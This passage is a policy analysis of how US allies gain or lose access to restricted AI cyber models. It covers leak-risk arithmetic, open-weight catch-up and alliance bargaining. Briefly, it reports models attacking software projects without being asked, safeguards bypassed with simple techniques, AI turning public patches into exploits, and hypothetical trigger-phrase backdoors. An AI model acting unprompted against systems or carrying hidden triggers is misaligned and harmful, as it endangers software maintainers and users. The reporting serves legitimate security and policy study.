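Britain also belongs to an international network of government testing bodies, which grew out of the plan that leaders attached to the Seoul Declaration in 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

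The members mainly share methods. For their first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model was open-weight, so no member needed the developer's permission or another member's help to get it. The exercise let them compare how they ran the same tests and examine why their results differed.

AISI's most useful contribution is probably Inspect, its free software for running such tests. National institutes in several other countries, including the United States, use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Shared software makes it easier for Japan to repeat a British test if Japan has access to the model.

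Each member of the network has to arrange its own access to a closed model with the developer, because an institute that tests one remotely never holds the weights and cannot share them. Members can exchange findings, as far as their agreements with developers allow. A Canadian institute could then learn from AISI that a model attacks software projects without being asked, but it would need its own access to check whether the same thing happens in French.

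## What does wider access do for security, and what does it risk?

A government that tests a model learns what attackers may soon be able to do, but its hospitals and banks are no safer until someone uses that model, or a similar one, to find and repair the flaws in their software. An organisation that gets the model early can start this work sooner, but it also adds a place from which the model can leak. The value of giving an ally early access therefore depends on how long attackers must wait for an equally capable model, and on how likely each extra user is to shorten that wait. Researchers have measured the wait several times but know much less about leaks.

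### The arguments for and against

Supporters of wider access say that a country's own defenders are most likely to search for flaws in software that only that country uses. They also argue that allied and American systems are connected, as von der Leyen said at Evian about banks. Telephone networks are connected too. BT, which runs much of Britain's network, became the first British company to announce that it belonged to Project Glasswing just as Anthropic withdrew the models, according to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*. American companies with offices in London use BT's lines, so they had an interest in what it might find. More users and testers may also notice faults that the developer missed.

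Opponents of wider access worry that any approved organisation may have a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a contractor who sells logins. A rival developer could also collect the model's answers and train its own model on them (distillation), and the copy might lack the original's safeguards.

Developers were giving users different levels of access long before Mythos. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, sharing it with selected partners first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, traces today's access tiers back to that precedent. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane named the general approach and argued that developers should keep a model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, so that they could restrict dangerous uses and stop users from modifying or reverse-engineering it.

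Shaun Ee and colleagues applied a similar idea to cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They proposed stricter limits for riskier capabilities, with priority for defenders even under the strictest limits. The 2026 dispute is largely about whether foreign defenders should get the same priority.

### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose a developer gives a restricted model to its first partners today, and an open-weight model with the same cyber ability appears 6.5 months later. That is the middle of the range Barry gave in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. A partner admitted today has 6.5 months to find and patch flaws in its systems before anyone can download a comparable model, while an ally admitted three months from now has 3.5 months.

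Suppose each user independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model to attackers during the 6.5 months. With *n* users, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 users and 18% for 200.

Making allies wait reduces the risk, because they have less time to leak anything. If 50 users start immediately and the other 150 start after three months, the chance of a leak falls from 18% to about 12%, but the 150 late users lose almost half their head start.

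| Assumptions | Head start if admitted at once | Head start if admitted after three months | Chance of a leak, 50 users | Chance of a leak, 200 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 5% | 18% |
| Open models catch up in 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% chance of a leak per user | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% chance of a leak per user | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 39% | 87% |

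The faster open models catch up, the more a delay hurts. If they take four months, an ally that waits three has only a quarter of its head start left. The leak figures depend mainly on the chance of a leak per user, which is a guess. They also assume that leaks are independent, which is doubtful because a single careless contractor might serve forty banks.

The example treats all leaks as equal, but some can do far more damage than others. Attackers who steal the weights have the model for good, while those who steal a login have it only until the developer notices, which may take days. A leak also harms people who never had access, whereas most of the benefit of early access goes to the users and their customers. A small chance of a very bad leak could therefore outweigh a large benefit to 150 organisations.

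The chance of a leak also rises with the number of users. With 3,000 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. A company that approves thousands of people, as OpenAI planned to, has to assume that some accounts will be misused or compromised, and limit the damage that each can do.

### How long is the head start?

In July, the British testing body AISI compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, the longer simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The gap was therefore four months on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. For most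 of 2025, it had been six to ten months.

American government testers at CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). But a Chinese model that does well in general may still be weak at hacking. Kimi K3, which had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on another benchmark in July, scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American test of cyber skills. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

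Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered it capable enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Anthropic also restricted release, but for much longer. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies, as Baptista and Chen reported.

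Anthropic's researchers considered GLM-5.3 one of the "similarly capable models" that Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start against. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the US government's testers rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

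On this view, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of less than five months, from 7 April to late August. Barry's estimate is less alarming because it puts GLM-5.3 level with models from six or seven months before August, before Mythos Preview launched. Both accounts may be right, because Anthropic's researchers emphasised that GLM-5.3 could build a complete exploit on its own, and a model can do that without matching Mythos Preview on every measure.

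The worked example can be compared with the case of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. On 8 December AISI reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its developer, Moonshot AI, had published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released. Some American organisations had used Mythos 5 for most of that time, with a two-week interruption in June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed its access only on 10 September, roughly two months before the Kimi weights were published. It also had OpenAI's latest models, so it was not defenceless in the meantime.

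AISI did not need to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro or trick it into helping. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. But the attacks were simulated, and a well-defended company may be harder to attack.

Open-weight models caught up with Mythos 5 in November, so the argument over that model is now largely moot. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, prematurely thought it was already "moot" by late June (Uren (2026)). But the leading closed models have improved again, and GPT-6 Astra has broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could do.

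Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If open models remain 6.5 months behind, an open model with Astra's skills would appear around mid-March 2027. Allies therefore have to ask for early access again with each large advance, and a place in last year's programme is of little help.

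### What have defenders done with the time?

The first users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in two months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for several months, and no comparable rise in attacks was visible.

That is what a successful head start would look like, but it is weak evidence that restricted release was the cause. Criminals may have been slow to adopt AI for other reasons. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that they held back partly because of cost and because they had little reason to change methods that worked.

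Researchers could also find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and the security company Aisle said in June that its own AI system had outperformed Mythos in several tests (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). Aisle sells that system, so its claim needs some caution. If the claim is right, an ally that cannot get Mythos loses less than the worked example implies, which assumes that access to one model is the only way to start patching.

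A better test would compare break-ins at organisations that had early access with break-ins at similar ones that did not. Counts of flaws cannot show whether access reduced break-ins, because a company might fix all 500 flaws it finds and still lose its data because an employee reused a password.

Finding and fixing flaws can also create a danger for people who have not yet installed the fix. Open-source projects often publish a repair before they send it to users, and an attacker can read the repair to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. The experiment worked as follows:

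1. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, including repairs that users had not yet received.
2. They gave it up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who visited.
3. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

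Setup and preliminary tests brought the total cost above $100,000, so a beginner could not have done the whole experiment for $1,000. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them.

The experiment is a reason for both early access and better coordination. If 200 organisations search the same open-source programs, the maintainers will publish more repairs, and each repair gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready for release, and releasing them faster. An ally outside the programme gets each repair at the same time as everyone else, but without warning, and may take longer to install it.

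In October there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known in the industry as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the strain on emergency teams might mean that the system was working, since more people were now trying to patch the internet. It could equally mean that people were finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Wider access would help an ally find its flaws, but the ally would also need enough engineers to fix them.

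### How much leaks?

Albergotti reported, citing a single unnamed source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. This is the most serious public allegation of a leak. If the group used a partner's account, the case supports stricter vetting. If it broke into Anthropic's own systems, the number of partners may have made no difference.

There is better evidence of a market in access to AI models generally. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had combined automated hacking tools, made for testing a company's own defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller might sell other people's logins, or open accounts under false names and charge customers to use them.

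These resellers show that remote access can leak even when the developer keeps the weights, but not that access to Mythos has leaked. In Martin's account, the NCSC did not say which models the resellers offered, and the access they sold could be to ordinary public models. Nor did it say how many attacks used resold access and how many used open models, so the 0.1% in the worked example remains a guess.

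The attacks were mostly unsophisticated. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had observed. Against these attacks, an ally would have gained more from checking its passwords and exposed systems than from a place in Glasswing. That may change as attackers get models that can find unknown flaws, a danger that early access is meant to reduce.

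Developers know more about misuse than they publish. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and about two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Nobody can calculate a misuse rate for vetted partners from this figure, because most of the period came before Mythos Preview and the figure covers only people Anthropic caught. If Anthropic and OpenAI published how many approved users they had removed, and why, governments could estimate that rate instead of guessing.

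A user can also cause harm by accident, as AISI did when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. Vetting a user's intentions does not prevent this.

The evidence on copying is even weaker. thenote.app's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios story, mentions researchers' suspicions that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by training it on their answers, but gives no evidence. Both American models were on sale to the public, so if the suspicion is correct, keeping allied agencies away from Mythos would not have prevented the copying. A restricted model should be harder to copy than a public one, because the developer has fewer users to watch and can notice when one of them collects an unusually large number of answers.

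### The cost to alliances

The worked example leaves out how allies react when Washington denies them access. The British think tank Chatham House argued in July that keeping American models from allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis caused by AI, such as a financial crash. In *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), it said that such restrictions weaken "the evidence base and trusted cooperation" that countries would need.

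AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects without being asked. This finding is useful to American companies as well as British ones.

The loss of trust is harder to measure. The German Marshall Fund reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against the June restrictions within a week, but that trust between European and American security workers "remained robust" after years of joint operations. Three weeks after the US government lifted the controls, British and American testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Technical cooperation therefore survived one short interruption, but the damage was greater among politicians, who began to plan for losing access again.

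Export controls on frontier AI also cannot work without help from the allies that hold parts of the chip supply chain, as the German Marshall Fund points out. None of these countries is known to have relaxed its chip controls because of the June order. But a government that has just lost access to American models will find it harder to persuade its companies to give up sales to China for the sake of American security.

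RUSI is more concerned with who makes the decision. It describes the June order as part of the "securitisation" of AI, in which officials treat a subject as so grave a threat that a small group may decide it without the usual public debate. RUSI thinks this affects access by leading governments and companies to set up separate systems with different rules, depriving countries outside the United States of a say, and leaving each developer to bargain with Washington alone. A company that the Pentagon has already labelled a supply chain risk would find it hard to refuse a request, even one described as voluntary.

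RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some security attention and that there are good reasons for graded access. It objects to access tiers when outsiders can't see the criteria and those denied access can't appeal. It contrasts the US order's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model. RUSI also worries that the focus on frontier models distracts from basic security, and the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks partly supports that concern.

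Open political debate had not produced a better answer, though. Governments had discussed AI at summits for almost three years without deciding who should use a dangerous model, and Congress had not passed a law on the subject. A minister who must respond quickly to a possible weakness in a model cannot wait for either. RUSI's argument is therefore more convincing about the rules, which officials can debate in advance, than about emergency decisions.

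### The case for secrecy and speed

The US government has a stronger case for acting alone than its public statements suggest. If open models catch up in five months, a month spent consulting allies uses up a fifth of the head start. On 12 June, officials believed that people could already use Fable 5 to prepare attacks. If they were right, every hour of consultation would have let attackers collect more working exploits, which nobody can take back. If they were wrong, they could restore access later, as they did after 18 days. An official who is unsure may therefore reasonably choose to cut off access before consulting allies.

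Secrecy can protect how the government gets its information, as well as the tests and the names of partners. To explain why it suspected a Chinese group of using Mythos, the government might have had to reveal how it knew. It may also have offensive reasons for secrecy. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The agency can no longer use a flaw to enter a foreign network once an ally finds it and the software's maker repairs it. No official has publicly given this as a reason for narrow access, but it would matter to an intelligence agency. Leaving the flaw unrepaired also leaves American and allied hospitals exposed to it.

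These arguments justify keeping secrets from the public better than from close allies. The Five Eyes countries already exchange intelligence that none of them publishes, and in June their cyber agencies jointly warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. The US government could tell a small group of allied agencies in confidence which model worried it and why, at some risk that one of them would leak the information.

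The need for speed is also a reason to choose allied partners before a crisis. Vetting an agency and checking its security takes time, but most of that work does not depend on which model comes next, so a government that had done it in advance could give the agency access to a new model on the first day. The faster open models catch up, the more an ally loses from each month of waiting, so the urgency that Washington can cite in its own defence applies to its allies too.

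The evidence so far favours admitting a few allied cyber agencies and operators of critical networks at the same time as their American counterparts, under the same security requirements. In the worked example, adding ten such organisations to the first 50 raises the chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.8%, and each of the ten gains three months. If the risk per user were ten times higher, the same addition would raise the chance from 39% to 45%. The case for admitting thousands of foreign users to the least restricted models is much weaker, at least until developers publish how often approved users leak or misuse their access.

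## How are US allies protecting themselves against losing access?

A state that depends on American models can bargain for assured access, build its own models, use open-weight ones or buy from several suppliers. Most allies are trying a mix of these. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, said in early July that governments had decided to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

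| Course | Main cost | Time needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain for access | Concessions on trade, regulation or ties with China | Months | Washington changes its mind |
| Build models at home | Billions of dollars for anything near the frontier | Years | The models lag, and they run on American-designed chips |
| Use open-weight models | Servers, and staff to run them | Weeks to months | Developers stop publishing new weights, and the best ones are Chinese |
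| Buy from several suppliers | Duplicate contracts and testing | Weeks to months | Washington restricts all the American suppliers at once |

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of the chips, minerals, energy and networks that AI depends on. The first signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

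The Pax Silica declaration, which appears in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, lists frontier models among the technologies that partners should work on together. The signatories also promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. This is the closest any of these governments has come to promising access in writing, but it commits them only to try and does not define a trusted partner. It did not protect Britain, Japan and the other early signatories in June, when they lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day as countries that had never signed.

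The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU anyway on 25 June, when Europeans still could not use either model. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to strengthen supply chains and create business for European companies. Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Finland and Sweden have also signed individually, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. The member states let the Commission sign only after American reassurances, and eastern members in particular wanted guarantees that they would receive AI chips. They had reason to ask, since the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put Poland in a lower group than Germany.

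France, the loudest sceptic, described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Supporters answered that Europe does not make enough advanced chips to act alone and would have more influence over the rules as a member. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the EU joined without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment.

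Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, told the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that he did not answer its questions about Anthropic, but said the United States was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not be attacked. He did not mention that a restriction also takes the model away from the people who defend allied networks.

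Membership has become more demanding since then. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the June summit. In it, officials warned that a country could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes them as writing, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Countries that joined China's initiative would lose the shared investment opportunities that members would get. Kazakhstan was the only country in both.

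In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries complained of vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also disliked the administration's wording on superintelligence. Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the EU nor any of its members signed.

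The ten countries agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including software, from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. They set up five working groups but took on no treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Commerce Department gave much the same reason for cutting off foreign users in June, so the commitment might make it harder for an ally that signed to object to another cutoff.

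Pax Silica has produced little else so far. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but found few tangible results and no clear public-private partnerships, and he notes criticism that it leaves out Canada. The United States has proposed a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how it will pay for them. Anthropic raised 260 times as much as the proposed fund in one funding round this year. An analyst quoted in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* thought that investments under the agreement would take five, or more realistically ten, years to pay off. The agreement therefore does very little for governments that need to know whether they can use a model within the next year.

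### What do allies have that Washington needs?

Europe needs Nvidia's chips for its data centres, but the United States also depends on European technology. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland supply equipment for mobile networks. Outside Europe, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory in AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs.

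On paper this is a lot of bargaining power, but it is hard to use as a threat, mainly because it works slowly. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 within hours of Lutnick's letter. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, chip factories would keep running the machines they already have, and American AI companies might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, and Europe would eventually run short of chips too. ASML also buys essential parts from the United States, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly.

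European countries would also find it hard to use ASML's exports as joint leverage, because the Dutch government issues the export licences and would bear most of the consequences of a dispute over, say, an Italian bank's access to Mythos.

Allies can more plausibly offer to keep helping with chip controls on China in return for guaranteed notice before any cut-off. But American officials would want an exception for emergencies, and they considered June an emergency. They might more easily agree to let allied agencies keep the previous version of a model while a dispute lasts.

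The United Arab Emirates wants a say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that partners should take part in the process so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Shared standards would require the Emirates to enforce American-style restrictions on its own companies, including those that do business with China. It seems at least partly willing to do this. In February G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a framework for meeting Pax Silica's compliance requirements, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The country can also offer money. Bean names three foreign investors in connection with the Pax Silica fund, including the Emirati state investor Mubadala.

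Washington could still act quickly if the partners agreed only on the criteria in advance, left emergency decisions to American officials, and reviewed those decisions together within a few days. The Emirates would know what to expect, though it would not have a veto.

### Europe's laws and the planned dialogue with Washington

The EU is also trying to bargain directly with the United States. At the start of July, an EU delegation was there to settle the scope of a future technology dialogue, how often the two sides would meet and at what level. Axios expected the dialogue to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. It would be broader than the "trusted partners" idea officials discussed at Evian, and potentially more useful, because the EU could discuss the subjects where it has something to offer alongside the one where it needs help.

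The Trump administration thinks that Europe should contribute more and that its weak position is its own fault. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," Trump told Axios. He said Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially" and called it "crazy" that Britain left energy in the North Sea untapped for environmental reasons. Axios reported that the White House now judges allies by how they can help the United States win the AI race.

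Some of this is fair, since Europe has no company to match OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and expensive electricity makes it a harder place to build data centres. But European regulation did not cause the cut-off in June. Britain and Japan, which have nothing as strict as the EU's AI Act, lost access on the same day as Germany. And if Europe followed Trump's advice and built a stronger industry, it would need American models less and have less reason to do what Washington wants.

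Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "Our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation." The Commission has good reason to refuse. If the EU weakened a law in exchange for access to a model, it would need a new vote to restore the law, while the Commerce Department could withdraw the access with a letter.

The EU may be more open to discussing how it enforces its laws. In June the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, would be responsible for bringing Washington into a dialogue about EU digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026)). Discussing cases would not change the law itself, but it could still benefit a company under investigation.

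Virkkunen has also tried to play down the disagreement. In September she argued that American courts end up policing technology companies too, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reports that she also pointed to state laws and was speaking at a summit where Washington argued the opposite. If she is right, the EU's laws should become less of an obstacle over time. But that would not secure access to a model, because Lutnick's stated reasons in June had nothing to do with European law.

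### Building models at home

Before the cut-off, Canada and the EU had announced plans to build more of their own AI. In early June, Canada proposed to help middle powers (countries with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer) develop an alternative to the big AI companies. At about the same time, the European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package, with measures to support European AI and a revised Chips Act to strengthen semiconductor supplies.

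The events of 12 June gave US allies a reason to protect themselves against losing access. On the way to Evian, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and wanted measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology to be adopted quickly (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

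Both governments have much less money to work with than the American companies.

| Who | Funding | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €20 billion fund planned for large AI data centres | February 2025 |
| Canadian government | C$2 billion over five years for AI computing | April 2024 |
| Mistral AI, France | €1.7 billion raised in one round | September 2025 |
| Cohere, Canada | $500 million raised in one round | August 2025 |
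| Anthropic, United States | $65 billion raised in one round | 2026 |

The European and Canadian figures are older than Anthropic's, and governments and companies may have found more money since, but the gap is too wide to close in one good year. OpenAI and Anthropic also had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), so they can pay for much of their growth from sales.

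There is a similar gap in computing power. The Commission planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A site of that size might use 150 to 200 megawatts, depending on the chips. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September, had a power capacity of 946 megawatts. The EU would need about five gigafactories to match that American site. Planning, connecting and equipping a gigafactory usually takes years, and American companies will keep building in the meantime.

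Pooling money is the sensible response, and Canada's plan for middle powers moves in that direction. Cohere has already bought the German developer Aleph Alpha. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wants to extend the company's partnerships to every G7 country, under a standard that guarantees "ownership of models, data, and local compute". But if Canada hosted a shared model that Germany helped to pay for, the Germans would want to know whether a future Canadian government could cut off their access. Giving each partner a copy of the weights would solve this, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal them.

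Governments also mean different things by "sovereign" AI. At the New Delhi summit in February, American officials promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country that buys American chips and runs its own model on them gains some independence, because Washington can refuse to sell it more chips but cannot easily switch off the ones it has. A country that rents an American model through a local data centre gains much less, because the developer can still end the service, even though the data may stay in the country.

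A home-built model gives a country time. If the United States stopped selling chips to France, Mistral's existing models would keep working but fall further behind each month. That is a much milder problem than losing a service overnight, and many public bodies could tolerate it. France has already begun to require civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video-conferencing system. Video-conferencing software is far easier to replace than a frontier model, but moving thousands of officials to a new product takes similar work in both cases.

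### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government that can't wait years for its own model can download an open-weight model made by someone else. On 3 December the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated the gaps from general benchmark scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

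Three months is a short delay for most work. A ministry that used September's models to draft letters, translate documents or write ordinary software could still use them for those tasks equally well. By accepting the delay, it would also get a copy that nobody can take back, which no American developer offers for its best models.

The weights are free or cheap, but running them is expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has roughly 1.4 terabytes and costs several hundred thousand dollars. A small agency might manage with one or two servers. A government with hundreds of thousands of employees to serve would need many more, along with engineers to maintain them and add the safeguards a closed developer would normally provide. An agency that already has servers could start within weeks,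 but one that has to buy them will wait longer.

The gap is wider for the cyber work that started the dispute. AISI's tests suggest it is about five months between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka compared open models only with closed ones on public sale, so his estimate leaves out the less restricted models that vetted defenders use. Criminals can download an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else, so an ally that relies on one gets no head start.

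Relying on Kimi would also mean relying on China. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, cannot cut off access as Anthropic can, because a government can keep using a model it has downloaded. But Moonshot can delay its next model, as Z.ai did in August, or decline to publish it, and the Chinese government could tell it to do either. At the current pace of progress, after a year without new releases, an ally would be using a model about fifteen months behind the frontier.

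Hidden behaviour is harder to guard against. A developer could train a model to write subtly flawed code when a particular phrase appears, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase might never see it happen. Any developer's weights carry this risk, and it isn't known to affect Kimi, but governments will worry about it more when the developer answers to Beijing. An agency can reduce the risk by running the model on machines with no internet connection and having people or a different model check its code.

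Washington may also object to allies using Chinese models. Stanciuc connected the August draft letter to cheap Chinese models taking customers from American companies. The letter's warning concerned China's diplomatic initiative, not the use of its models, but a country whose ministries used Kimi would find it awkward to ask for early access to Mythos.

Ergo avoids most of these difficulties but adds another three months' delay. An ally could use it for sensitive work and Kimi where the risk is low. Amazon could stop publishing too, or the US government could discourage it, but neither could recall the copies already abroad. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can fence off hardware supply chains but that software leaks between the American and Chinese blocs. An ally will therefore probably always have some decent model to use, whatever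 Washington decides about the best ones.

### Buying from several suppliers

Carney's advice to diversify is the quickest to follow. By July, diversification gave the EU some protection. It was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, but Regnier said it already had GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI. Legion LegalTech, by contrast, relied on one model, Fable 5, for its platform.

Adding a second supplier requires extra work as well as another subscription. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so an organisation has to adapt its software and test it again, and a bank may need its supervisor's approval for each model it uses. The process can take weeks for a simple writing tool and many months for a system that handles payments.

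Using two American suppliers protects a customer against a quarrel with one company, a technical failure or a price rise, but much less against the US government restricting access. For several days at the end of June, foreign organisations could not use the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies' older models stayed on sale, so most customers could have kept using those.

To guard against the US government cutting off access, customers need at least one supplier outside its reach, such as Mistral or Cohere, or an open-weight model on their own servers. The backup has to keep essential services running until access returns, which took nineteen days for Fable 5, but it does not have to match the best American model. Few organisations will know whether their backup is good enough until they test it. A hospital could switch off its main model for a day every few months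 and see what stops working.

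## What do forums beyond the G7 offer on access?

No other forum that took up AI in 2026 can give a country access to a closed frontier model. American and Chinese companies own the models, and their governments can restrict exports. The forums can offer test results, training, a say in the rules and perhaps computing power. Many of their members already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download without a forum's permission.

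| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers on access |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Cooperation, and training places from China |
| United Nations | 193 member states | A voice for every country, shared scientific evidence and a proposed framework on risk |
| Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies by 10 November | Shared test methods and some test results |
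| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Possibly AI standards in 2027 |
| US-China talks | The two governments | A channel for reporting incidents to each other |

### China's cooperation organisation

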